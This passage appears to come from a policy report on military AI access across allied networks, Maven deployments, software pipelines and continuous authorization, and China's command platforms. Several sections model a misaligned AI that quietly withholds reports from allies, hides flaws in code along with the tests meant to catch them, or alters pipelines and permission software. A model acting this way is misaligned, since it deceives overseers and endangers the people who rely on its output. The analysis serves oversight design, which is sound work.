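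### The Mission Partner Environment and AUKUS

The United States implements FMN through its Mission Partner Environment. American forces used to build separate networks for different coalitions, so an officer who worked with several groups of allies might need several computers. The Pentagon wants to replace many of these networks with shared services, in which software compares the user's nationality and duties with the label on each file. The 2022 JADC2 strategy made better information sharing with partners one of its five lines of effort.

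Shared services save equipment and time, but they make labels and user records more important. A mistake in one label on a shared service could open a file to people from a dozen countries, whereas separate networks give an officer from one coalition no connection to another coalition's files.

Most public evidence of allies working inside CJADC2 comes from exercises. More than 6,000 people from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, France and New Zealand took part in Project Convergence in the spring of 2025. That November, Canada and Britain joined an experiment in Nevada that included automating parts of the kill chain, according to The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026). Engineers can prepare a connection for an exercise and remove it a few weeks later, so these events don't show how much the countries share day to day.

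AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is mainly an arrangement for sharing military technology. Since September 2024, an American exemption has let approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange many defense items, including software and technical data, without separate export licenses. Technologies on an exclusion list still require licenses. The exemption doesn't give a British officer an account on an American network, and the three countries still share everyday intelligence through older channels, such as those of the Five Eyes (the AUKUS countries, Canada and New Zealand).

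AUKUS makes it easier for all three countries to use the same AI. In a trial in England in April 2023, they exchanged AI models and retrained some while drones were in flight. They later began testing common algorithms on P-8 patrol aircraft to process sound from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. If those algorithms overlooked a particular type of submarine, all three countries could miss it, even if their aircraft were not connected.

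### One report on its way to an ally

Suppose an American drone films a missile launcher near the border, and a Polish artillery unit is close enough to hit it. An American analyst writes a report with the launcher's position, attaches the video, and marks the report secret. Because the United States originated the report, American rules determine who else may have it.

The disclosure policy sets which categories of military information each foreign government may receive, and up to what level of classification. Officials must also consider whether sharing would benefit the United States and whether the recipient would protect the information. Poland might be allowed to receive a launcher's position but not drone video of it, which could reveal how well the camera works.

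A foreign disclosure officer, who has the authority to approve such releases, then removes the video and approves the position and time. The new version gets a label such as "REL TO USA, POL", meaning the United States and Poland may see it. A gateway checks the label and sends the report to the mission network, where Poland's own gateway accepts or rejects it. Polish rules then determine which Polish officers can open it.

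The United States can't take the report back after delivery. Poland would normally need American consent to pass it to a third country. But if a Polish AI agent included the position in a summary for the German brigade and dropped the label, it could violate that requirement without anyone noticing.

Each of these steps delays the report, and the launcher may drive away in the meantime, so there is a strong case for automating at least some of the steps.

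### Machine-Assisted Disclosure

The Maven Smart System (MSS) has a feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure for managing what is shared with partners. CSIS reviewed Palantir documents that describe a central portal that tracks disclosure policy, processes requests, and automatically sends "releasable products to partner networks". The portal includes a policy library that uses a large language model. A disclosure officer could presumably use the library to check whether the rules allow Poland to receive a launcher's position.

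The library needs permission only to read and recommend. Automatic delivery also requires permission for the software to write to a network that other countries use. That permission does not let the software task anyone, but the Polish battery may fire because of what it receives.

The AI's authority depends on who decides whether a report is releasable. If the officer decides, the software only delivers the report for her. If a language model decides and the portal acts on its answer, her commander has in effect delegated the disclosure decision to the model. CSIS's description fits both designs, which differ greatly in risk.

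Suppose the portal handles 500 reports a day for ten partner networks and makes the wrong decision on 1 percent of them, or five reports. If it wrongly released all five to every partner, 50 copies would go out, and nobody could recall them. Wrongly withholding them would leak no secrets, but the partners might never find out, since they can't ask about a report they don't know exists. An AI could deliberately keep information from an ally this way without sending any false messages.

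Reviewers would therefore have to check a random sample of the refusals as well as the releases. Officers should also see the text of the rule next to the model's answer. Otherwise, if the library left out an exception, everyone who asked the same question would make the same mistake. The danger would grow if the Pentagon also let AI assign the original classification, as its new pilot program might. One AI could then give a report too low a classification and another could send it abroad, with no person involved at either step.

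### NATO's own Maven

NATO also runs its own headquarters, which bring together data from many members. On March 25, 2025, its communications agency, NCIA, bought a version of MSS for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists large language models among the system's tools and intelligence, targeting and planning among its uses. The purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months from when the alliance first stated what it needed.

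NATO bought Maven from Palantir without a competition. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that, according to a representative of NATO's military headquarters, nine member countries were already using the software. NATO planned to demonstrate it at an interoperability exercise that year but, for technical reasons, not to test it formally alongside the other systems there.

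In August 2025 more than 100 people attended training in Norway, with separate versions for ordinary users and developers, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025). NATO's own programmers and data engineers develop the system alongside Palantir's. This should make NATO less dependent on the company, but it also lets more people build tools with access to the alliance's data.

By March 2026, NATO had installed the Maven Smart System at its military headquarters in Belgium and at a command in the Netherlands, and a command in Norfolk, Virginia, was next. In *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*, Rozouvan quotes the Norfolk command's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." Morley also urged care over how the system was "pouring data in and pulling data out".

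In June, NATO declared that Maven had reached "full technical operational capability". The word "technical" suggests that the software was ready, but not necessarily that every headquarters had enough trained staff. NATO uses Maven to follow Russian troops, analyze intelligence and plan operations, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Times.

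Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a summary of a Dutch broadcaster's report, states that Palantir's Maven platform gets full access to NATO's classified network. This could mean only that NATO allows Maven to run on the network, or it could mean that Maven can read everything on it. The second is a far broader permission, and a short news summary is weak evidence for it.

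In October 2026, Ukraine reported that its military satellite terminals from SpaceX had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. The cause was disputed, but many Europeans began to wonder whether an American company could also switch off Maven. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Europe, denied it, saying "There are no kill switches" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). He added that customers had full operational control and could run the software without Palantir's help.

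If he is right, neither Palantir nor the US government can disable an ally's headquarters during a war. But if Palantir discovered a dangerous flaw in one of its AI tools, it also couldn't stop every copy of the tool at once. It would have to warn each customer, and each would need somebody on duty with the authority and the permission to shut the tool down.

### Poland, Britain and Australia

Poland is the latest ally to buy Maven for its own forces. In November 2026 its defense ministry signed a five-year, $300 million contract with Palantir's Polish subsidiary. The ministry plans to use the software for logistics, cyberdefense, training, reconnaissance and command, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* that it will be called Saturn.

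Poland already uses IBCS for its air defenses, and what an AI in Saturn could do would depend on how Poland connects the two systems. A one-way link from IBCS to Saturn would only let the AI read more data, in the form of air tracks. If Saturn could also send data back, the AI might influence which aircraft the air-defense crews treated as hostile.

Britain's plans extend across all its services. In 2025 its government announced more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, which it wanted in place in 2027. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation disables it. This is close to the American idea of linking every sensor to every shooter, but Britain may find the links easier to build because its force is much smaller. An AI with permission to task units through the finished web could reach a larger share of Britain's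 forces than an AI in any single American service's network could reach of America's. Palantir is also a partner in Britain, under an agreement on military AI that the Ministry of Defence announced in September 2025.

Australia's joint air battle management system has a narrower purpose, closer to that of IBCS. It will connect sensors and weapons to defend against aircraft and missiles. In April 2024 the government gave Lockheed Martin Australia an A$765 million contract to build the first version. Lockheed also works on the US Army's NGC2 network. Having a common supplier doesn't mean the two systems share any code, but engineers often reuse parts that work, and a flaw in a reused part could affect both systems.

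### Do national gates contain an AI?

Supporters of federation can point out that an AI with every permission in Saturn would have none on Germany's network. Each country can also turn down a supplier it doesn't trust. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, and in April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to access the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff help run the system, and that any who did would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country. Germany could reject Maven and remain part of FMN, which requires common standards but doesn't require members to use the same product.

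A national gate, like a gateway between classification levels, does little to stop false information. If an AI in Saturn reported a missile launcher that did not exist and Poland shared the report, Germany's gateway would probably accept it. A German commander might then order a strike, even though the AI had no permissions on any German system.

Critics also argue that common suppliers recreate the concentration that federation is supposed to prevent. Buying Maven gives Poland the same software as the United States, including any flaws, although it doesn't give Poland's copy access to the American one.

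Sharing software also makes allies worse at catching one another's errors. Suppose five allies receive a false report, and each has an even chance of recognizing it as false. If they check it independently, the chance that nobody catches it is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. If all five rely on the same software and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 1 in 2, the same as if only one ally had checked.

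Common standards are less of a problem than common software. Two companies can implement the same standard with different code, so a bug in one product need not exist in the other, and a country can change suppliers without leaving the federation. But common standards let a false report spread further, because every partner's software can read it.

Some governments want a European supplier. In July 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany pledged to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defense, starting from a French system called Arcadia, according to Stanciuc's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reports that officials admit Europe cannot yet match Palantir's scale and operational experience. A second platform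 would give the alliance more variety. If every European ally adopted it, they would depend less on the United States but would still share the same software flaws.

Smaller allies may not have the resources for much variety in design. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Defense One that allies often lack American resources, experience and scale, and that his office was helping some of them avoid mistakes it had already made. It is sensible for a country with few engineers to copy a design that works, but it will also copy any mistakes that nobody has found yet.

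Federation therefore protects well against one captured or misaligned agent that tries to move from country to country, but much less well against a flaw that several countries installed themselves or a convincing false report. The protection is weakest at NATO headquarters, where one platform combines what many national gates have let through. An ally that uses Maven could recover some independence by checking a sample of incoming reports with a different company's model, or by having its own analysts look at the original images.

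## Software pipelines and standing approval to deploy

National gates and classification gateways inspect the messages that enter a network. A network also receives new software, which can change how its computers handle every later message. The software arrives through a pipeline, a series of mostly automatic steps that takes code from a developer to the machines that run it. The Pentagon lets some teams send updates through their pipelines without asking for approval each time. An AI that could change code in such a pipeline might alter programs it has no account on.

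### From a developer to a headquarters

Suppose an Army developer is fixing an error in the program that draws bridges on a headquarters' map. She edits the code and "commits" it, which adds the change to the project's shared record along with her name and the time. A colleague may review the change before it goes into the main version.

The pipeline then runs automated tests. One test might request a known bridge and check that it appears in the right place. Scanners search for security flaws in her code and in the components the program borrows from other developers. The pipeline also produces a list of those components, called a software bill of materials. If somebody later finds a flaw in a component, an administrator can look up which programs use that component.

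If the code passes, the pipeline builds it into a package and signs the package with a secret key. The headquarters' servers check the signature before they install anything. A valid signature shows that the package came from that pipeline and that nobody has altered it since, but the code could still be harmful, because the pipeline signs any change that passes the tests.

Before the program runs on the network, an authorizing official responsible for the system's security must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If the official accepts it, the package goes out, perhaps to hundreds of servers. If it has to move up to a secret network, it passes through a gateway first.

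### Platform One and Kessel Run

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, defines a software factory as the people, tools and processes that let teams continuously deploy software for a particular group of users. The Air Force has two of the best-known software factories.

Platform One, which dates from 2018 according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Platform One Tackles Next Phase in Software Delivery*, supplies software parts that other teams build with. Its Iron Bank is a store of containers, which are packages that hold a program and all the files it needs. In Federal News Network's *Platform One looks to enhance, build on software factory services* (2024), Major Matthew Jordan, the program's chief of product, compared the containers to Lego bricks. When his team repairs a container in the store, every team that uses it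 can easily pick up the repair, but a harmful change could spread the same way.

Platform One also offers Big Bang, a ready-made platform for running containers. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Big Bang can cut the time needed for software approval from years to 90 days. In April 2026 the Air Force was seeking a contractor to maintain Big Bang in classified and unclassified environments, according to Govly's *Air Force Seeks Platform Stewardship for Big Bang (BB) Platform* (2026).

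Kessel Run writes software for the Air Force's 21 air operations centers, where staff choose targets and produce the air tasking order. Its main product, KRADOS, combines refueling plans, aircraft movements and targeting options in one display. The Air Force has begun installing it in the centers, so a change to KRADOS could affect air campaigns in more than one region.

Bryon Kroger, who helped lead the Kessel Run software factory in its early days, said it was "failing" by 2022 and blamed both the Air Force and some of his own decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots ‘Back to the Future’*. In February 2026 Kessel Run announced a program for the next generation of air operations centers. It wants them to include AI and aims to award the contract in June 2027, according to the magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’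 Air Operations Center*.

### One approval or a standing approval

An authority to operate (ATO) is official approval for software to run on a military network. In the traditional process, a team gathers evidence about its system, and an official judges the system as it stands. A significant change can require another review.

*Outpaced*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the authorization to operate (ATO) process a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly. It quotes a former intelligence officer who believed some civilians had died because of software. He said critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". Slow approval is also risky, because people keep using the faulty version while a fix waits.

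Under a continuous authority to operate, the official approves how a team produces software instead of approving each new version. The Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria* bases this approval on the team's processes, skills and platform. The team may then deploy updates that stay within agreed risk limits and the approved system's boundary. For example, approval for a map program shouldn't let the team turn it into one that sends fire missions.

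The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo by the department's senior information security officer, sets three conditions for this authorization. Officials must be able to monitor all of the system's security controls, as close to real time as feasible. Defenders must be able to respond to attacks in real or near-real time, and scanning and patching alone are not enough. The team must also follow an approved pipeline design that protects the software from tampering and human error. As MeriTalk notes, a system needs an ordinary authorization to operate before it can be put forward for a continuous one.

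The department's chief information security officer makes the final decision, and the approval has no expiry date. The department can withdraw it, for example after a security incident caused by poor practice. Even then, the system can keep its ordinary ATO, so software the team has already deployed may keep running. To remove a harmful update, somebody would still have to find it and restore an earlier version.

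The memo called continuous authority a "privilege" and the "gold standard". In September 2025 the Department of War announced a reform that makes continuous approval a general goal. The department criticized the older framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, and promised to replace "snapshot in time" assessments with automatic monitoring. The new process has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles. The DoD CIO's online library still lists both the 2022 memo and the instruction on the previous framework.

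The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* lists reciprocity as one of ten principles, under which organizations accept one another's security assessments. If the Army has spent three months checking a mapping program, the Navy doesn't have to repeat the work, but it loses the chance to notice something the Army missed.

### Faster approval in 2026

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that getting from a first public announcement to an authorization to operate (ATO) "could be 18 months", Defense One reported. That period includes choosing a company, signing a contract and completing the security review. A company that released a new AI model every three months would release six in that time. Stanley called the approvals a bottleneck and said the department was trying out AI to shorten them.

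The Army's answer is Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that companies can submit code to an Army pipeline and get results almost immediately, even before they have a contract. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to receive a "green check mark" within minutes. He also wrote the 2025 memo that criticized NGC2 for hosting applications nobody had assessed. Another Army official said the aim was to make the process more accessible, "not to lessen the security requirements".

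After the check mark, the code moves into a protected cloud environment for sensitive unclassified data, and the company can distribute it to the Army from there. Chiulli is also discussing reciprocity with the other services (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). If they accept the Army's results, a flaw that Gatekeeper missed could enter several services' networks.

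The Pentagon's 2027 budget documents, which DefenseScoop quotes, include money to maintain a pipeline through which third-party vendors "develop and field applications on" the Maven Smart System (MSS). In them, the Pentagon promises "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for the wider program but doesn't specify which data such an application may read, or whether its maker can update it without a new approval.

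### Why a pipeline can reach further than an application

NGC2 combines more than 40 applications. An AI allowed to edit the code of just one could misuse whatever permissions that application has. If it can instead edit a component that 25 of the applications share, the next update could carry its change into all 25. If it can change the pipeline's own tests and build steps, every application that passes through the pipeline is exposed.

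The AI's row in the access matrix might show only permission to edit a code repository, but the code it wrote would run with the permissions of the programs it changed. The AI could also alter the software that enforces permissions, if that software came through the same pipeline.

Separate pipelines limit the damage that any one of them can cause. If the air-defense launchers in IBCS accept only packages signed with IBCS's own key, a pipeline for map software can't install anything on them. *Accelerated Mission Software* tells the services to treat pipelines as "critical infrastructure" and protect them according to the missions they support. By that standard, the pipeline for a targeting application needs at least as much protection as the application.

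SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software for managing computer networks. Between March and June 2020, it distributed updates to its Orion product that intruders had secretly altered. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature. That December, SolarWinds told the Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed them.

The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, equal to about 0.6 percent of the 18,000 customers. The update had given them access to many more potential victims than they pursued. About nine months passed between the first altered update and its public discovery.

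On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. No intruder was involved. By CrowdStrike's account, it sent out the update at 04:09 Universal Time and withdrew it 78 minutes later. CrowdStrike had checked the update before releasing it, but a bug in the checking program let it pass.

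CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages. A military team could do the same by installing an update at one headquarters and waiting a day before sending it to the rest. This works well when a fault crashes machines immediately, but it would have done little against the altered SolarWinds updates, which caused no obvious trouble for months.

Neither figure translates directly to a command network. Classified networks are separate from the internet, and there is no public count of the military machines that any one pipeline supplies. The number of machines may not matter much for a central platform, because an altered MSS application might run on only a few servers and still mislead thousands of users.

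### AI that writes code

*Accelerated Mission Software* encourages the services to use AI in software development. It calls AI-generated code "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. The code must go through the same or similar reviews and tests as human-written code. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety.

This is a sensible minimum, but somebody has to decide which functions are critical. A team might not count the order in which a map lists nearby buildings, but if a change moved schools to the bottom of a long list, a targeting officer might never see them. The instruction also exempts software funded as research or as a prototype until it enters acquisition or operational use. The line between prototype and operational software is not always clear. In 2025, for example, soldiers fired howitzers with the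 NGC2 prototype.

Some military teams already write code with AI. Developers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it goes into use, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This suggests that they check the code seriously, though it doesn't show how many flaws remain in the code they accept.

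In June 2026 about 30 people at Kessel Run took a two-day course in building applications with AI. According to Blumenstein's *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery*, their instructor said that such an application would have taken four to six months two or three years earlier, and that AI now lets one person "play all those roles". Five months is about 100 working days, so the course compressed the work roughly fiftyfold. A one-week security review would once have been a small part of the schedule, but would now take longer than writing the application. The case for having AI review code grows stronger as AI produces more of it.

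According to CSIS, neither the government nor its suppliers have said publicly whether AI writes any of the code for MSS. In March 2026, Undersecretary Emil Michael praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding, which suggests that the department was at least considering AI for writing code. The September instruction requires projects to record which models they used to generate or test software, so officials should eventually be able to find out, but it doesn't require them to tell the public. The records may also be hard to keep accurate. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, Defense Department guidance for developers, warns that agents complicate the history of a piece of code when they write or substantially change it.

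A military team that used an AI coding tool would depend on the tool maker's software pipeline as well as its own. In July 2025 a version of an Amazon coding assistant that an intruder had altered stayed available for two days, and the product had more than 964,000 installations, according to War on the Rocks. The altered version did no damage, but only because the intruder had made a mistake.

### One model in several roles

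Suppose an AI writes code that imports bridge positions from another system. The code reads latitude first, but the other system puts longitude first. If the same model writes the test, it may repeat the mistake, and the test will pass. Another copy of the model, reviewing the work, may also miss it. The log would show an author, a tester and a reviewer, although all three were copies of one model.

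A reviewer that shares the tests' blind spots can miss many more flaws than an independent one. Suppose a team's code contains 100 serious flaws in a year and its tests catch 90. An independent reviewer who catches 80 percent of the rest would let two through, while a reviewer with the same blind spots as the tests would let all ten through. If the model writing the code and tests is misaligned, the tests might catch fewer than 90, since a model that hid a flaw on purpose might also write a test that avoids it.

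Gatekeeper could lead to one company filling the roles without anybody planning it. The Army expects to begin using OpenAI's models in early 2027 to help check code. A company might write its application with Codex, and the finished application might rely on ChatGPT to answer officers' questions. OpenAI would then have supplied the tool that wrote the code, one of the tools that checked it and part of the product. These could be different models, but two models from the same company probably share more weaknesses than two from different companies. Chiulli plans to admit other providers after the first phase, which would let the Army check the code with a model from a different company.

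According to Mitchell, the AI models will strengthen existing security tools, combine their reports and help developers choose what to fix first. These roles are advisory, but if the check mark came to depend on a model's assessment and officials accepted it without looking further, the model would in effect be accepting risk on the Army's behalf. The Army hasn't said publicly whether a person will approve each check mark.

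Supporters of AI review can answer that it finds flaws much faster than people do, and that without it, flaws usually wait in a long queue rather than getting a careful expert's attention. The 2025 memo on NGC2 reported more than 600 possible flaws that still needed assessment. At half an hour per flaw, one analyst would need more than 300 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. An AI could sort them much sooner and leave the worst for the analyst. CSIS also notes that using AI agents to write and test MSS's code could improve its security.

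The reply is convincing as long as AI review adds to the other checks. Chiulli says many good validation tools already exist and that he doesn't want AI to repeat their work. Keeping those tools would help, because an ordinary scanner doesn't share a language model's blind spots. The September instruction also requires independent government testers to run periodic cyber tests. The testers could plant known flaws in practice code and count how many the AI finds, so officials know its error rate before they rely on the green check mark.

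## China's integrated command platforms

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is pursuing much the same goal as CJADC2, but with more centralized control. If one center in Beijing could monitor and direct everything, an AI working there could do more harm than one in any single American headquarters. Outsiders know little about how close the PLA is to having such a center. No auditor publishes findings on Chinese command networks as GAO does on American ones, so most of the evidence comes from translated Chinese texts, procurement notices and American assessments.

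### From Beijing to the theater commands

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and its highest command is the Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the country. On December 31, 2015, Xi began a reorganization meant to make the services fight together. The reorganization created a Joint Staff Department under the CMC and replaced seven military regions with five theater commands, according to CNA's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*. A theater commander now directs the army, navy and air force units in his region, while the services train and equip them. Xi also cut the CMC from 11 members to seven and removed the service chiefs from it. Jamestown Foundation's *The New PLA Joint Headquarters and Internal Assessments of PLA Capabilities* concludes that the changes concentrated leadership further in the CMC.

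The Central Military Commission has a joint operations command center in Beijing, and Xi took the title of its commander in chief in 2016. Each theater command also has its own center. If a Chinese satellite detected an American destroyer east of Taiwan, the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, could send aircraft or a submarine. But its commander might not be able to order an attack with a DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile. NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, considers strategic strikes with such missiles to be under national command, like nuclear weapons. An AI in the theater's center might therefore help find the destroyer but have no connection to the system that launches the missile.

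Xi established the Information Support Force, the newest part of the structure, in April 2024, when the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and network units since 2016. According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the new force oversees the PLA's network information systems, provides communications for the whole military and gives the theater commands intelligence. It reports directly to the Central Military Commission. An AI with administrator permissions there might affect every theater, for example by delaying messages or changing who can open a database, despite having no authority to order a strike.

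In May and October 2024, the Eastern Theater Command's center ran Joint Sword-2024A and 2024B, large exercises that simulated a blockade of Taiwan with army, navy, air force, missile and coast guard units. The second also included an aircraft carrier from the Northern Theater Command. Both took place at short notice, so they are fair evidence that the center can coordinate many units quickly, but weaker evidence about how it would handle real strikes. The Department of War expects the PLA to struggle to coordinate strikes by several services and to assess the damage fast enough to recommend a second attack.

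### The integrated command platform

The integrated command platform is the PLA's shared command software and the closest Chinese counterpart to an American integration layer. Specialists outside China were writing about its development by January 2014. The Pentagon's annual reports from the mid-2010s described the PLA as extending the platform to lower-level units so that different services could communicate. They also described Chinese command systems that let headquarters share intelligence, logistics information and weather reports, and let a commander send orders to several units at once.

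If the platform carries orders as well as information, an AI inside it could have permission to read information, recommend actions or task units, depending on its account. But these descriptions are about ten years old. No public list shows which units use the platform today or which systems it connects, and its permissions are not public. Outsiders can't tell whether an account at a theater command could send an order straight to a ship's computer or only a message for the captain to read.

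More is publicly known about the physical network. The PLA has its own fiber-optic cables across mainland China and out to its artificial islands in the South China Sea. An enemy could cut these cables but couldn't jam them. Ships and aircraft have to use radio and satellite links, which are easier to disrupt. An AI in Beijing might therefore have a reliable connection to every theater headquarters but lose contact with a fleet far out in the Pacific.

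The PLA has also had trouble joining its older systems. After the PLA created its theater commands, Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Theater Joint Intelligence Organization Operations* described its intelligence system as "stove-piped", meaning that each branch kept its data to itself. The problem apparently persisted, since *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 for ways to manage and move data across different networks. More recently, the PLA Daily, the military's own newspaper, has called for joint training among the services to be regular and better coordinated, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*. Such articles are useful evidence because the newspaper has little reason to invent weaknesses, although it may stress them to make officers train harder.

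### Multi-domain precision warfare

In 2021 PLA writers began to describe "multi-domain precision warfare" as the military's core operational concept, an idea of how to fight that guides later plans and exercises. According to the Department of War, the PLA would connect its sensors and command systems under centralized command and use them to find weak points in the way American forces fight together. It would then attack those points with forces from every domain. It would use AI to analyze large amounts of data quickly.

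The concept reflects a theory of war as a contest between systems. According to DKI APCSS's *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* (2026), the PLA believes the winner will be the side that keeps its own system working while breaking the enemy's. For example, instead of trying to sink five destroyers, the PLA might shoot down the radar aircraft that finds their targets and jam their satellite links. The ships would still have all their missiles but might not know where to fire them.

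American officials say the concept is meant to counter JADC2, as C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) reported. The timing is consistent with this, since JADC2 dates from 2019. But DKI APCSS traces the underlying ideas to the early 1990s, when Chinese strategists concluded that the American advantage lay in linking forces together. JADC2 therefore probably influenced the concept but was not its only cause.

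China's concept both imitates the American effort and treats its connections as targets. The more headquarters rely on the Maven Smart System (MSS), the more the PLA could gain by disabling it. American analysts think similarly about Chinese networks. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) recommends attacking them in wartime to create uncertainty and increase tension between military commanders and political officers. Each side would thus have a strong reason to capture an AI on the other's network. Secretly changing its recommendations might do more damage than shutting it down, because staff would keep using it.

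### AI tenders and Chinese language models

Probasco and colleagues at CSET examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, or about 12 a day. In these requests, military units invite companies to offer a product or service. Many had little to do with command, such as those for virtual reality equipment and factory robots.

The requests for command tools varied widely. One was for software to predict how political events would develop, another for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to support reconnaissance and fire across domains, and a third for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. An AI controlling those aircraft would need permission to task them. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, which would require permission only to read data and make recommendations.

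A tender shows what somebody in the PLA wanted but doesn't establish that a unit received it. Many of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The researchers could not determine whether the requests led to working systems. Others would also have trouble checking the findings, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the references as too sensitive.

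In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the PLA had sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese language models, for a command system. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA had also explored using these and other Chinese models on isolated networks to develop software and run AI agents. This account is an agency story that a website revised with AI, so its details may be unreliable. It doesn't describe what the command system does, so the models might help choose targets or only summarize messages.

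DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. The PLA can install them without the developers' help, and the developers could not withdraw them, so a contract dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic would matter less. But American intelligence agencies can download the same models. They could search their own copies for an image or phrase that makes a model overlook a ship, and the same input might still work after the PLA had adapted the model.

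California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the judgment in the Pentagon's annual report that China expects the next military revolution to come from "intelligentized" warfare, with AI throughout the joint force. The Pentagon also thinks the PLA is "almost certainly" working to use more AI in its war games, which let staff compare possible plans before a commander chooses one.

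The table separates what the PLA uses from what it has tried, requested or described.

| System or idea | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theater joint operations command centers | Fielded | The Eastern Theater Command's center ran both 2024 exercises |
| Integrated command platform | Fielded, but its present extent is unknown | Pentagon reports from the mid-2010s |
| Joint command with forces from two or more theaters | Tested | Joint Sword-2024B |
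| AI for decisions, combining data and finding targets | Tendered | Probasco and colleagues |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Tendered | Probasco and colleagues |
| DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system | Tendered, in the form of servers | A secondhand account of the House committees' report |
| More AI in war games | Written about, probably in development | Department of War |
| Multi-domain precision warfare with AI throughout | Written about | Department of War |

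There is no public evidence that the PLA has fielded any of the AI entries. It may still have such systems in service, since it would have good reason to keep them secret. The CSET tenders are also two to nearly four years old, and a prototype that failed in 2023 might work well with a model from 2026.

The PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can keep this promise. China has also affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement would prevent an AI from choosing a conventional target for an officer to approve after a quick look.

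### Does central control concentrate access?

The Chinese design could well give an AI more reach than the American one. Its short chain of command runs from the commission to five theaters and their units, and one force oversees the networks. If all five theaters sent their tracks to Beijing, an AI with permission to edit the combined picture could mislead China's leaders about every region at once. In the United States, by contrast, GAO found that the services were building their parts of CJADC2 largely in isolation.

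Central approval also creates pressure to automate. If an attack on a ship needed three approvals and each took five minutes, a ship moving at 30 knots would travel nearly 14 kilometers in that time. Leaders could reduce the delay by letting junior officers decide, but they may not trust those officers' judgment. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision support as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. An AI that advised the few people at the top could then have more influence than one that advised many junior commanders.

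Authority over a unit doesn't guarantee a working connection to it. A commander in Beijing may have the right to order a missile brigade to fire even if the brigade's computers can't read the navy's radar data. *Understanding the Vulnerabilities in China's New Joint Force*, from 2021, predicted that the PLA would keep decision-making highly centralized but struggle to integrate domains at the theater level. If that is still true, an AI at the center would reach less of the force than the command structure suggests.

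Fear of disloyalty could also limit an AI. RAND (2025) lists both highly centralized command networks and fragmented command structures among the measures that insecure governments use to prevent coups. A centralized network gives an AI at the top wider access, while fragmentation makes it harder for any officer or program below to control many units. RAND argues that such measures make a military less effective in combat. According to Asia Times' *Questioning China's ability to fight* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party regards its political control as a strength.

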